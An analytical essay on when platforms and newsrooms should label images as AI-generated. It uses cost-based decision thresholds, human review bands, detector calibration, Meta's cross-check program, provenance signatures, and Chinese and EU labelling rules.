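These opinions may partly reflect which errors people come across. In an audit cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files with standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. In a sample of content on sensitive subjects, the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. Users can sometimes spot a missed fake themselves, when a hand has too many fingers or the scene is absurd. A few people in the focus groups said they would lose trust fastest if an obviously synthetic picture had no label. But when a real photograph is wrongly labelled, viewers usually have no visible clue that the label is mistaken.

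Missed fakes also did harm in the experiment, where people were more likely to believe false claims with AI-generated pictures when only some of the pictures were labelled than when all of them were. A platform that labels very cautiously would falsely accuse fewer photographers, but its users would keep seeing unlabelled fakes, and those who did not recognise the fakes might assume the pictures were real because they had no label.

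## Should the threshold rise when an image matters more?

Decision theory only partly supports requiring stronger evidence to flag the main picture of a massacre than to flag a holiday snapshot. If public attention makes a wrong flag and a missed fake worse in the same proportion, the best threshold for a yes-or-no decision does not change. Greater attention does justify sending more pictures to human reviewers, provided the reviewers are accurate and fast enough.

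### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the evidence gives an image a probability *p* of being fake. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong flag and *M* the cost of a missed fake, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the image then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because the flag is wrong only if the image is authentic. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when

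*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for any choice between two classes. If a wrong flag does 4 units of harm and a missed fake does 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An image with a 70% chance of being fake should go unflagged, because flagging it would do 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of harm on average and leaving it alone would do 0.7.

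The values of 4 and 1 are invented, and for a fake that could start a riot the ratio might be reversed, which would put the threshold at 0.2. The usual default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) states this assumption in its prompt for a GPT model, which includes the sentence "Both mistakes cost the same" and asks for a verdict of fake from 50% upward. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but anyone who copies the prompt to check a war photograph also adopts the assumption that both errors are equally bad.

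Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, which can count one harm twice. A platform might assign a cost of 4 to discrediting an authentic photograph and also a benefit of 4 to leaving one alone. The difference between the two outcomes would then be 8, and the threshold would rise to 8/9, or about 0.89, although nothing about the photograph had changed.

### When salience moves the threshold

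Let *S* stand for salience, with *S* = 1 for an ordinary picture and *S* = 100 for one where each error does 100 times as much harm. The costs become *SW* and *SM*, and the threshold is

*SW* / (*SW* + *SM*) = *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The *S* cancels, so with harms of 4 and 1 the threshold is 0.8 for both pictures. A higher threshold would protect more of the famous authentic photographs, but it would also let through more of the famous fakes, each of which also does 100 times the usual harm.

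The threshold changes only if the harm from one kind of error grows faster than the harm from the other. In Elkan's credit card example, the threshold for refusing a purchase falls as the amount rises. Refusing a legitimate purchase annoys the customer, which costs the bank $20 whatever the amount, while approving a fraudulent one costs the whole amount. Elkan also assumes that the bank gains $20 by stopping a fraud and earns 2% on a legitimate purchase. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%.

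For photographs, the usual argument is instead for a higher threshold, because a wrong flag on a picture everyone knows might discredit the whole labelling system as well as the picture. At *S* = 100, the ordinary losses are 400 for a wrong flag and 100 for a missed fake. If damage to the system adds 500 to the loss from a wrong flag, the threshold rises to 900/1,000, or 0.9.

But missing a famous fake also damages trust in the system. If that adds 125 to the cost of a missed fake, the threshold returns to 0.8. Wrong flags on famous pictures are also easier to correct. If that halved the cost of a wrong flag from 400 to 200, and neither kind of error damaged trust in the system, the threshold would fall to 0.67. Nobody seems to have measured these effects well enough to show which is largest, so the case for a higher threshold on famous pictures rests on a guess about how errors affect trust.

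### The base rate changes the probability

A news agency's pictures include far fewer fakes than anonymous uploads do. This should affect which pictures a platform flags by changing *p*, while the threshold, *W*/(*W* + *M*), stays the same.

The distinction matters because platforms set thresholds on a detector's score, which reflects the mix of images the developer had in mind. Suppose a detector's scores are accurate probabilities for a set that is half fake. By Bayes' rule, the same score means a lower probability where fakes are rarer. Elkan proves a general formula for converting between any two base rates, on the assumption that the fakes and the authentic images themselves look the same as before. For a cost threshold of 0.8, it gives these results:

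| Share of checked images that are fake | Score needed before flagging |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.987 |
| 0.1% | 0.99975 |

An agency photograph may therefore need an almost perfect score before a flag is worthwhile, even though the costs are the same in every row. The reason is the photograph's source, not its fame, though this can look like leniency toward famous pictures because many of them come from agencies. If a platform converted its scores this way and also raised the cost threshold because fakes are rare, it would count the base rate twice.

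### Review as a third choice

Some cases are too uncertain for either automatic answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and decline in between. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only when the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. More generally, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the system should decline when the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds the penalty for declining.

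For an image, declining means sending it to a person. Let *r* be the cost of that review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than an automatic flag if *r* is less than (1 − *p*)*SW*, and cheaper than leaving the image alone if *r* is less than *pSM*. So the platform should

- flag automatically if *p* > 1 − *r*/(*SW*)
- clear automatically if *p* < *r*/(*SM*)
- review everything in between.

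Salience no longer cancels, because reviewing a picture costs the same however many people have seen it. With *r* = 0.5 and the same error costs of 4 and 1, the platform reviews images whose probability of being fake is between 0.5 and 0.875 when *S* = 1, and between 0.005 and 0.99875 when *S* = 100. A picture with a 90% chance of being fake therefore gets an automatic flag if it is ordinary (*S* = 1) but goes to a human reviewer if it is famous (*S* = 100).

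In this sense, the threshold for automatically flagging an image does rise with salience. The threshold for automatically clearing one falls by much more, so a famous picture with only a 2% chance of being fake still goes to a reviewer. This calculation doesn't support simply leaving famous pictures unflagged unless their scores are extreme, because without a reviewer the right threshold is still 0.8.

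Review stops being worthwhile for pictures that matter very little. With these costs, the two thresholds meet at 0.8 when *S* falls to 0.625, and at any lower *S* the platform should decide everything automatically. A shortage of reviewers also narrows the review band. If each review took time away from other urgent cases and *r* rose to 5, the band at *S* = 100 would run from 0.05 to 0.9875.

### Reviewers make mistakes

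Much depends on the assumption that review is always right. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people to judge whether photographs were real or AI-generated. The photographs were of the kind used as evidence in everyday disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. The collection had 200 authentic pictures and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on fakes from the two best generators, which is no better than guessing.

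Reviewer errors limit the width of the band even when a picture is so important that the reviewer's time hardly matters. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of authentic pictures and 10% of fakes, the band runs from about 0.31 to 0.97. If they are wrong about 35% of each, roughly the overall error rate of Tan and colleagues' participants, it shrinks to between 0.68 and 0.88. If they are wrong half the time, the band disappears and the threshold is 0.8 again.

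A professional who can obtain the original file, phone the photographer or find a second camera angle should do much better than a volunteer who only looks at the picture, but this kind of review is slower and more expensive. If a platform's reviewers see only the image and the detector's score, their review may add little more than another guess.

Chatbots would not be a sufficient replacement. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested accepted every authentic picture, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Their errors were largely unrelated to people's errors, so chatbots and people could still be useful together.

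### Waiting costs more when everyone is watching

The harm from delay does grow with salience. Suppose waiting for a reviewer adds 0.2 × *S* to the loss from each review. The platform should then clear an image below 0.2 + 0.5/*S* and flag it above 0.95 − 0.125/*S*.

| Salience | Images to review, ignoring delay | Images to review, counting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.70 to 0.825 |
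| 10 | 0.05 to 0.9875 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.005 to 0.99875 | 0.205 to 0.949 |
| Extremely high | almost everything | 0.2 to 0.95 |

The band still widens with salience, but its limits approach 0.2 and 0.95 instead of expanding to include almost everything. If waiting cost 0.8 × *S* or more, review would never be worthwhile at these error costs, no matter how famous the picture is.

In practice, review can take longer than a post takes to get most of its engagement. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that about 78% of non-viral Facebook posts reached 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day, while viral posts took two days. Meta told the Oversight Board, for its opinion *Meta's cross-check program*, that decisions about certain high-profile users' posts could take more than five days on average. A label added after five days would miss most of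 the people who engage with a typical post.

Treating the harm from delay as fixed is also a simplification, because leaving a picture unlabelled during a review does harm mainly if the picture is fake. Suppose 80% of a picture's audience sees it before the reviewer decides. At *S* = 100, the platform should then review pictures between about 0.025 and 0.83. Above 0.83 it should flag at once, because leaving a probable fake unlabelled for most of its audience would be worse than flagging it without review. Slow review can therefore bring the threshold for a famous picture almost back to 0.8.

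### Scores are not probabilities

All of these formulas require the probability that an image is fake, but detectors produce scores, which may not match that probability. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the images that score 0.9 are fake, about 60% of those that score 0.6 are fake, and so on. Many detectors are poorly calibrated.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared three deepfake detectors' scores with the truth in 61 tests on different generators. The average gap between the score and the actual share of fakes ranged from 0.02 to 0.58, and the detectors were most overconfident where they were least able to tell fakes from authentic material. The gap correlated with that ability at about −0.98 for two detectors and −0.95 for the third. A high score is therefore least trustworthy on unfamiliar kinds of fake, where users most need help.

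Scores can also be too low. On images that had circulated online, the system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gave scores of around 0.65 to groups in which about 87% of the images were fake. Someone applying a threshold of 0.8 directly to the scores would not have flagged those images, even though their actual probability of being fake was above the threshold.

Commercial tools have this problem as well. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 difficult fakes and 21 real images. Hive ranked the images well, giving a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image about 90% of the time. But 0.5 was a poor threshold for it, because at that setting it caught only 30% of the fakes.

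One remedy is to shift the threshold using images like those the detector will face. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) fit a single correction on a small sample and add it to all of a detector's scores. Detectors commonly mistake new kinds of fake for real images, so the correction tends to make them flag more. It also gives equal weight to the rates of wrong flags and missed fakes. A newsroom that considers wrong flags four times as bad as missed fakes would need to change that weighting, or the correction could move its threshold in the wrong direction.

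Yang and colleagues assume that authentic images look much the same in training and in use. This is doubtful for news photographs, since a new file format or phone camera can shift their scores. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested detectors on one million smartphone photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, several detectors wrongly flagged almost none of the photographs, but they flagged more than half after the researchers recalibrated the thresholds on recent AI content. Even the best detector ranked a recent fake above a real image only 62% of the time, so no threshold would make its flags reliable.

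Calibration errors affect the review band too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. Separate thresholds for each class worked better in its tests on remote-sensing images. A platform could similarly choose its flagging and clearing thresholds from test results and use the formulas only as a starting point.

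A review rule would also need a check for unfamiliar images. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model cannot separate the classes, from novelty, where an image is unlike anything in the training data. A detector can give a novel image an extreme score, and a rule based only on the score would then flag it automatically. A separate filter should therefore send such images to a person first.

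### Error rates too low to verify

At *S* = 100, ignoring delay, the platform should flag automatically only above 0.99875. At least 799 of every 800 images it automatically flags should then be fake. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 2,400 flagged images of known origin with no mistakes.

The matching false positive rate is even harder to test. If 5% of the images are fake and the detector catches 60% of them, it can wrongly flag at most about one authentic image in 25,000, or 0.004%. Confirming that rate would take roughly 76,000 authentic images without a false positive. *REALIS* (2026) has unusually large test sets, each with between 50,000 and 60,000 real images, but even 60,000 without a false positive would be too few. One detector, LASTED, flagged under 0.05% of those images, compared with the limit of about 0.004%. The test images would also have to resemble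 compressed pictures of a breaking event.

Good average calibration doesn't show that a detector's scores are accurate near the top of the scale either. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026), the best detector's scores were off by an average of 0.014 on one collection of videos, which is about 11 times the distance between 0.99875 and certainty. Its error near the top of the scale could be smaller than average, but that would need a separate test.

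Some testers set a limit on the false positive rate and measure recall within it, as *SynCred-Bench* (2026) does, so they don't have to estimate harms or probabilities. Detectors held to such a limit can miss many fakes. With false positives limited to 1%, the system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* caught 58% of fake images and just 24% of fake videos.

Another way to demand stronger evidence is to require a second detector to agree. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that, in tests on 4,000 images, the false positive rate was 20.7% when any one detector could trigger a flag, 1.7% when two had to agree, and zero when three did. On a smaller set, requiring the two most dissimilar detectors to agree also removed every false positive, but the pair caught only 7.5% of the fakes.

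An automatic flag based on a classifier's score is therefore hard to justify for highly salient pictures unless delay is harmful. In that case, the requirement falls to about 0.95. With the same 5% base rate and 60% recall, the false positive rate could then be as high as one in 600. Testing about 1,800 authentic images without an error would be enough to confirm a rate that low.

### Nobody knows in the first hour

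A newly posted picture's salience is hard to judge. The platform can partly account for this uncertainty by using the average salience it expects, because every cost except the reviewer's time is proportional to *S*. Suppose a new picture has a 99% chance of staying at *S* = 1 and a 1% chance of reaching 1,000. The average is about 11, and ignoring delay, the platform should review the picture if the probability that it is fake is between about 0.05 and 0.99. The small chance that the picture becomes famous justifies a review, even though it will most likely stay obscure.

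A single average is less safe if fakes and authentic pictures spread differently. If a fake would reach twice as many people as an authentic picture, the harm of missing it rises from 1 to 2 while the harm of a false flag stays at 4, and the simple threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The flag can also change how much attention a picture gets, since a platform may show a flagged picture to fewer people, or a screenshot of the flag may make an obscure photograph famous.

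Platforms can update their estimates of a post's future views as views accumulate. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) studies how to order human reviews when future views are uncertain. Its model uses each post's recent views and predicted probability of breaking the rules, and the goal is to minimise the number of times people see violating posts. Predictions are probably least accurate for a stranger's first upload from an unexpected attack, because there is no history to learn from.

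### What platforms do with reach

The review bands above come from invented costs. No platform seems to have published a rule that ties the threshold for an AI label to a picture's reach. The closest published practices concern posts that may break rules on subjects such as hate speech, and most of them use reach to decide which posts people review first.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator Facebook used to plan human review. In one case study, the decision to send a post to reviewers depended on its type, its views so far and whether a classifier's score was below a set threshold. In another, the simulator ranked posts by predicted views and gave extra weight to civic, health and COVID-related content. This ranking comes close to treating public salience as reach combined with consequence. With the extra weight, reviewers covered more of those topics but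 less of the most-viewed content overall.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a related measure at Meta, which adds a constant to a post's predicted future views and multiplies the result by the post's severity. The derivation gives a similar quantity, *pSM*, for the expected harm of leaving an image alone. When the number of reviewers is fixed, it is sensible to rank images for review by expected harm.

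Ranking posts strictly by reach would leave obscure ones with almost no review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) therefore uses the logarithm of engagement in its simulation, so that a few viral posts do not crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences. On this scale, a post with a million reactions counts only twice as much as one with a thousand. This departs from the cost calculation, but it may suit AI labels, because people who could correct a wrong flag on an obscure photograph rarely notice it.

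After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza for violence, hate speech and some other violations. These classifiers did not look for AI-generated content. The Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital and had rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. The lower thresholds may have contributed. According to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*, Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

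The cost rule partly justifies that decision. When posts surge and reviewers are scarce, *r* rises and the threshold for automatic action should fall. But it should never fall below *W*/(*W* + *M*), and the harm of removing authentic wartime evidence is a reason to set *W* high.

### Leniency that people can exploit

If a platform announced that it needs stronger evidence to flag famous pictures, forgers would have a reason to make their fakes look famous. They could buy views, use networks of fake accounts or persuade a celebrity to share the picture. The review band reduces this risk because pictures that get more attention also get a human check, not just a higher threshold for automatic flags. But while a picture waits for that check, it may spread without a label. Someone could also buy views for thousands of harmless pictures to fill the queue and delay review of an important fake.

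Secrecy makes this kind of manipulation harder, but it also hides favouritism. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for giving extra review to users selected largely for business reasons, without transparent criteria. It recommended public criteria and priority for expression that matters for human rights, and said that follower counts should not be the only test. A platform could follow that advice by publishing what makes an AI label eligible for extra review, while keeping the exact view counts and scores secret. It could also discount views from suspicious accounts, and stop recommending the picture during the review so that a forger does not benefit from the delay. An authentic photograph would also lose some of its audience during that time, and the platform should count that loss as a harm of the delay.

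## What should platforms and newsrooms do before they label a major image?

Human reviewers need evidence that the detector did not have, and the best of it usually comes from outside the picture.

### Why looking harder is not enough

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis by Das for the research group Epoch AI, found that American adults do little better than guessing, which would give 50%, on images from models released since 2025. They identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time.

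That figure concerns AI images, so it does not show how often people reject real ones. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* reports a test in which more than 50,000 participants recognised real photographs 74% of the time, and so called about 26% of them fake. The classifiers in *WildAIGC-Bench* called an average of 11.6% of real images fake, but they were tested on different pictures. If a reviewer catches 54% of fakes and rejects 26% of authentic images, a verdict of "fake" only about doubles the odds that an image is fake. When 5% of the images under review are fake, one that gets this verdict still has only about a 10% chance of being fake.

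War photographs may be especially hard for people to recognize as real, because fires and explosions often create unusual lighting. In a Microsoft quiz, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, participants made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. Real photographs with unusual lighting were among the most difficult, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

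Training helps somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts, who were 72% accurate at telling real images from AI-generated ones before training. Training raised their accuracy by nine percentage points, mostly because they recognised more of the real images, which means fewer false positives. They still got about one image in five wrong.

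Bad rules of thumb can make reviewers less accurate. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* tells reporters that several vanishing points in one building reveal an AI error, but an ordinary photograph of a building's corner has at least two, because the horizontal lines on each wall converge separately. The guide also treats shadows that point in different directions under one sun as impossible, although perspective can make parallel shadows fan out across a picture. A reporter who applied these checks literally would flag many authentic photographs. For high-stakes stories, the guide gives much better advice, which is to look for other pictures of the same event and consult forensic experts.

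### Evidence from outside the picture

A sensible first step is to look for the earliest copy of the image by running reverse image searches and asking people who posted it where they got it. This mainly prevents wrong flags caused by later compression or AI enhancement. For example, AFP searched for earlier copies of the picture from Kuwait and found a blurry version that detection tools classified as real.

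An early copy can also expose a fake, because it may contain a watermark that later, cropped copies have lost. According to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's public detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Finding an early copy can take minutes if the picture spread publicly, but the search may fail if the picture began in a private chat. Reviewers also have to compare the copies carefully, because a fake can start from a real photograph. GIJN describes a video of a supposed Israeli strike on Iran's Evin Prison that someone had generated from a 2023 photograph. The shrubs in the video had no leaves, although the strike supposedly happened in summer.

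An independent recording of the same scene from a second viewpoint can outweigh a detector's verdict. In an invented example, reviewers can find such a recording for half of authentic pictures but only 2.5% of fakes. If a detector's flag has put the odds of a fake at 2 to 1, finding a recording cuts them to 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance. The recording has to come from someone unconnected with the first source, since one person can generate several views of an invented scene. Finding and comparing footage may take hours, and for a killing with one witness there may be no second recording.

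Satellite imagery lets a reviewer compare the roads, roofs and hills in a picture with a real place. This can expose an invented location, or rebut a claim that the place in an authentic picture does not exist. But a match does not prove that the event happened, because someone may have added a missile or a body to a genuine photograph of the place. Recent imagery showing a collapsed roof or newly dug graves is more useful, but it may not be available on the first day because of cloud, cost or delay.

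The camera original is the best defence against an accusation of editing, as Paul Hansen's raw file showed. A newsroom can phone a photographer to ask for it, but a platform would struggle to do the same for thousands of strangers. Witnesses who fear being identified could let a trusted organisation inspect the file without publishing it. However, somebody can produce a genuine camera file by photographing an AI image on a screen, and EBU Spotlight found that SynthID failed to detect one such photograph. Reviewers should therefore also ask for the frames taken just before and after, which are harder to stage.

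If the camera signed the file when it took the picture, checking the signature takes very little time. A valid signature can prevent a wrong flag by showing that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It is weaker evidence of what happened before signing. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that a conventional camera working offline cannot provide high-confidence proof because its signing process is not secure enough. They recommend putting the process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. They also describe how an attacker could take a screen capture of an AI image, sign it with a stolen certificate and add a false claim that it came from a camera. Reviewers therefore need to check who signed the file and whether that signer is still trusted.

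A newsroom can do much of this checking before it publishes a picture, and can delay publication if the answers are unsatisfactory. A platform usually starts after the picture has spread, so it needs a way to decide which pictures to check.

### How Meta chooses what to review again

The best-documented working system is Meta's cross-check, which adds human review before the company removes a post or covers it with a warning. Meta did not design it for AI labels, but it addresses the same problem of choosing which possible false positives people should review. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022.

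Posts could enter cross-check in two ways. Accounts on Meta's lists got extra review whenever the company's systems flagged one of their posts. For everyone else, an algorithm ranked flagged posts by five factors:

- how sensitive or popular the topic was
- how severe the penalty would be
- how likely the flag was to be wrong
- how many people the post would probably reach
- who had posted it.

The first four match the expected harm of a wrong flag fairly well, so a platform could use them to rank disputed photographs. The fifth is harder to justify, since a stranger's picture of a massacre may matter more than a celebrity's. Cross-check also considers only posts that Meta has already flagged, so a system for AI labels would need another queue to catch fakes among the prominent pictures that the detector accepted.

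In early 2022, reviewers overturned between 70% and 80% of the ranked decisions they examined. The algorithm picked posts that were likely to be mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure Meta's general error rate. But there were too few reviewers, and if nobody reached a ranked post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Many of those penalties were probably wrong, even if the unreviewed posts contained fewer mistakes than the reviewed ones.

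Posts from listed accounts waited longer for a decision. Meta aimed to finish the first stage of review in 12 to 120 hours, but a final decision took about 12 days on average for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Flagged posts stayed visible during this time, which protected authentic material but also left harmful posts online. In one case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of another person without consent, and it received 56 million views before Meta removed it.

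The list also favoured powerful users. Reviewers had to deal with listed accounts first and examined other people's posts in the time left. About 660,000 users and other entities qualified in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta gave its highest sensitivity rating to accounts whose complaints might reach its chief executive, but had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to include. Based on these findings, the Board criticised Meta for letting business interests largely decide who was protected.

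Meta has since accepted part of this criticism. In replies to the Board, last updated in October 2024, it committed to clearing the backlog for listed accounts, setting time limits for reviews and separating business interests from human rights cases where possible. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly or let users apply for protection, because it feared people would exploit the system. Users can now ask Meta to leave them off the list, but Meta will not confirm whether they were ever on it. These commitments address the right problems, but they should be judged by how long reviews now take and how often they are correct.

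### How to show uncertainty

Because even a careful review can be inconclusive, platforms and newsrooms could show the public only results that are nearly certain. Young and colleagues recommend this for provenance checks. They treat a result as high-confidence if the file has a valid signed record whose hash, a digital fingerprint of the exact file, matches the file. A watermark also qualifies, but only if it leads to a stored record whose hash matches.

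Under this rule, a watermark alone would not be enough for a verification website to tell the public that a photograph is AI-generated. Forensic investigators could still see weaker signals, since they can combine them with other evidence. Young and colleagues suggest displaying the original thumbnail and the edited area when a valid record shows an AI edit, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. This would also make a reversal attack less effective.

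The drawback is that most disputed pictures would get no result. A screenshot has a different hash from the original, and most files have no signed record. People who want an answer may then turn to a less careful tool. Microsoft's report also recommends Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition the company co-founded. Still, giving no result is better than flagging a picture of a killing on weak evidence.

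China requires platforms to show more of their uncertainty. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, distinguish three situations.

| What the platform finds | What the label must convey |
|---|---|
| An AI marker in the file's metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No marker, but the uploader declares it AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| No marker or declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

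This is more honest than putting the same label on all three, but the wording depends on the type of evidence, not its strength. People who say their own picture is synthetic are usually right, yet the label reads only "may be". A small retouch can add a metadata marker that leads to the most definite label. "Suspected" could cover anything from a visible AI logo to a weak classifier's flag.

A "suspected" label on an authentic war photograph also gives people who deny the event nearly all the evidence they need, because a screenshot of the label looks official. The platform must also record its finding in the file's metadata, so a mistaken finding could remain attached when the photograph is posted on other websites. However, the measures forbid harming others through improper labelling, which should cover falsely declaring another person's photograph to be AI-generated.

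A label on a major image would be more useful if it briefly described the evidence instead of rating how suspicious the image is. A platform might write, "This copy has a Google AI watermark, but an earlier, less sharp copy does not." If the only evidence is a classifier's score, the platform should show the score only to its reviewers.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It also generally requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output, and can now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

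The EU requires labels on only some AI-generated or modified content, so EBU Spotlight's statement that all of it now needs one is too broad. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) refers to clear labelling "in key cases", including deepfakes. Article 50 exempts AI tools from the marking duty when they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material. A newsroom that labelled every brightened photograph as AI-generated would go beyond the law and mislead its readers.

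Article 50 covers disclosure by people who know they used AI. It does not set a maximum false positive rate for a platform that runs a detector on a stranger's photograph, and it gives the photographer no right to appeal a wrong label or have it corrected. Companies can be fined for failing to mark AI output, but Article 50 sets no penalty for wrongly labelling an authentic picture, so cautious companies may prefer to label too much.

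The European Commission published its final code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). But the code is voluntary, so a photographer could not use it alone to force a platform to withdraw a flag.

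Under the Digital Services Act, users generally have at least six months to complain free of charge when a platform removes a post or restricts its visibility for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The platform must decide the complaint in a timely way, though there is no fixed deadline, and it cannot leave the decision entirely to software. It is doubtful whether a label counts as a restriction if the post remains just as visible, so a photographer might have a clearer right to challenge the removal of a picture than a label calling it fake.

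### Appeals and corrections

Most appeal systems are for the person who posted the item, but that person may not have the evidence needed to contest a flag. A witness may have sent the photograph to a relative, who passed it to an activist with a large following. Platforms should also accept appeals from the photographer, the people shown and any news organisation that holds the original. They would have to screen these appeals, because the makers of a fake could pose as witnesses.

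In an appeal, speed matters more than the number of stages. Most posts get most of their engagement within a day or two, so an appeal that takes a week mainly corrects the record. For a major picture, a platform should aim to have a qualified person look at new evidence within hours. If the evidence is credible, the platform can withdraw the label while the review continues. Many viewers would probably take even an "under review" label as a warning.

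A platform can review its decisions without waiting for an appeal. Meta also has a queue for reconsidering likely false positives after it has acted, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The queue is ranked by factors similar to those in cross-check, and reviewers look at it only when they have time. A similar queue for AI labels would help witnesses who are offline, in custody or unaware that anyone has called their picture fake. Platforms should reserve staff time for it, because reviewers have no time to spare during a major event.

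If a matching system has applied a mistaken label to other copies of an image, the platform should correct the original entry in its database and then remove the label from every copy, including those posted by people who never appealed. It should also tell other companies that received the verdict about the correction.

Platforms can easily overlook the people who saw a wrong label. Meta's description of its reviews of public-interest content mentions notifying the account that posted the item, but not its viewers, and Article 50 does not require anyone to notify them either. Yet a platform often knows which users saw or shared a labelled post. Messaging all of them could remind some of an accusation they had forgotten, and experiments on other false claims suggest that a correction would repair only part of the damage. A reasonable compromise is to notify everyone who shared or commented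 on the post and leave a visible correction on the picture for everyone else. The correction should give the reason, for example that a second photographer recorded the same scene.

Newsrooms have a similar duty when they publish a detector's verdict. If the verdict is wrong, they should correct both the article and the social media posts that promoted it, since many people will have seen only the headline.

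### When there is no signed record

Few witnesses have a camera that signs its pictures, so a missing signature is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 2% of authentic pictures from an event arrive with a valid camera signature and no fakes do. If 5% of the pictures are fake, a missing signature raises the chance that a picture is fake from 5% to only 5.1%.

A missing record would be stronger evidence of a fake if nearly everyone had such a camera. If 90% of authentic pictures arrived with a valid record, a missing one would raise the chance of a fake from 5% to about 34%. But in a poor town where people use old phones, or during a shutdown when they pass files through apps that strip metadata, the share with a record might still be 2%, and a missing record would be weak evidence.

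Young and colleagues expect that people may become more sceptical of pictures without signed provenance records as those records become more common. They suggest that verification tools might then need to state that provenance "cannot be asserted", and point to citizens' recordings of atrocities as cases that require other evidence. Such a notice should explain that most authentic pictures from the same place may also lack a record. Otherwise, anyone could strip the record from an authentic photograph, circulate the copy and present the notice as proof that it was fake.
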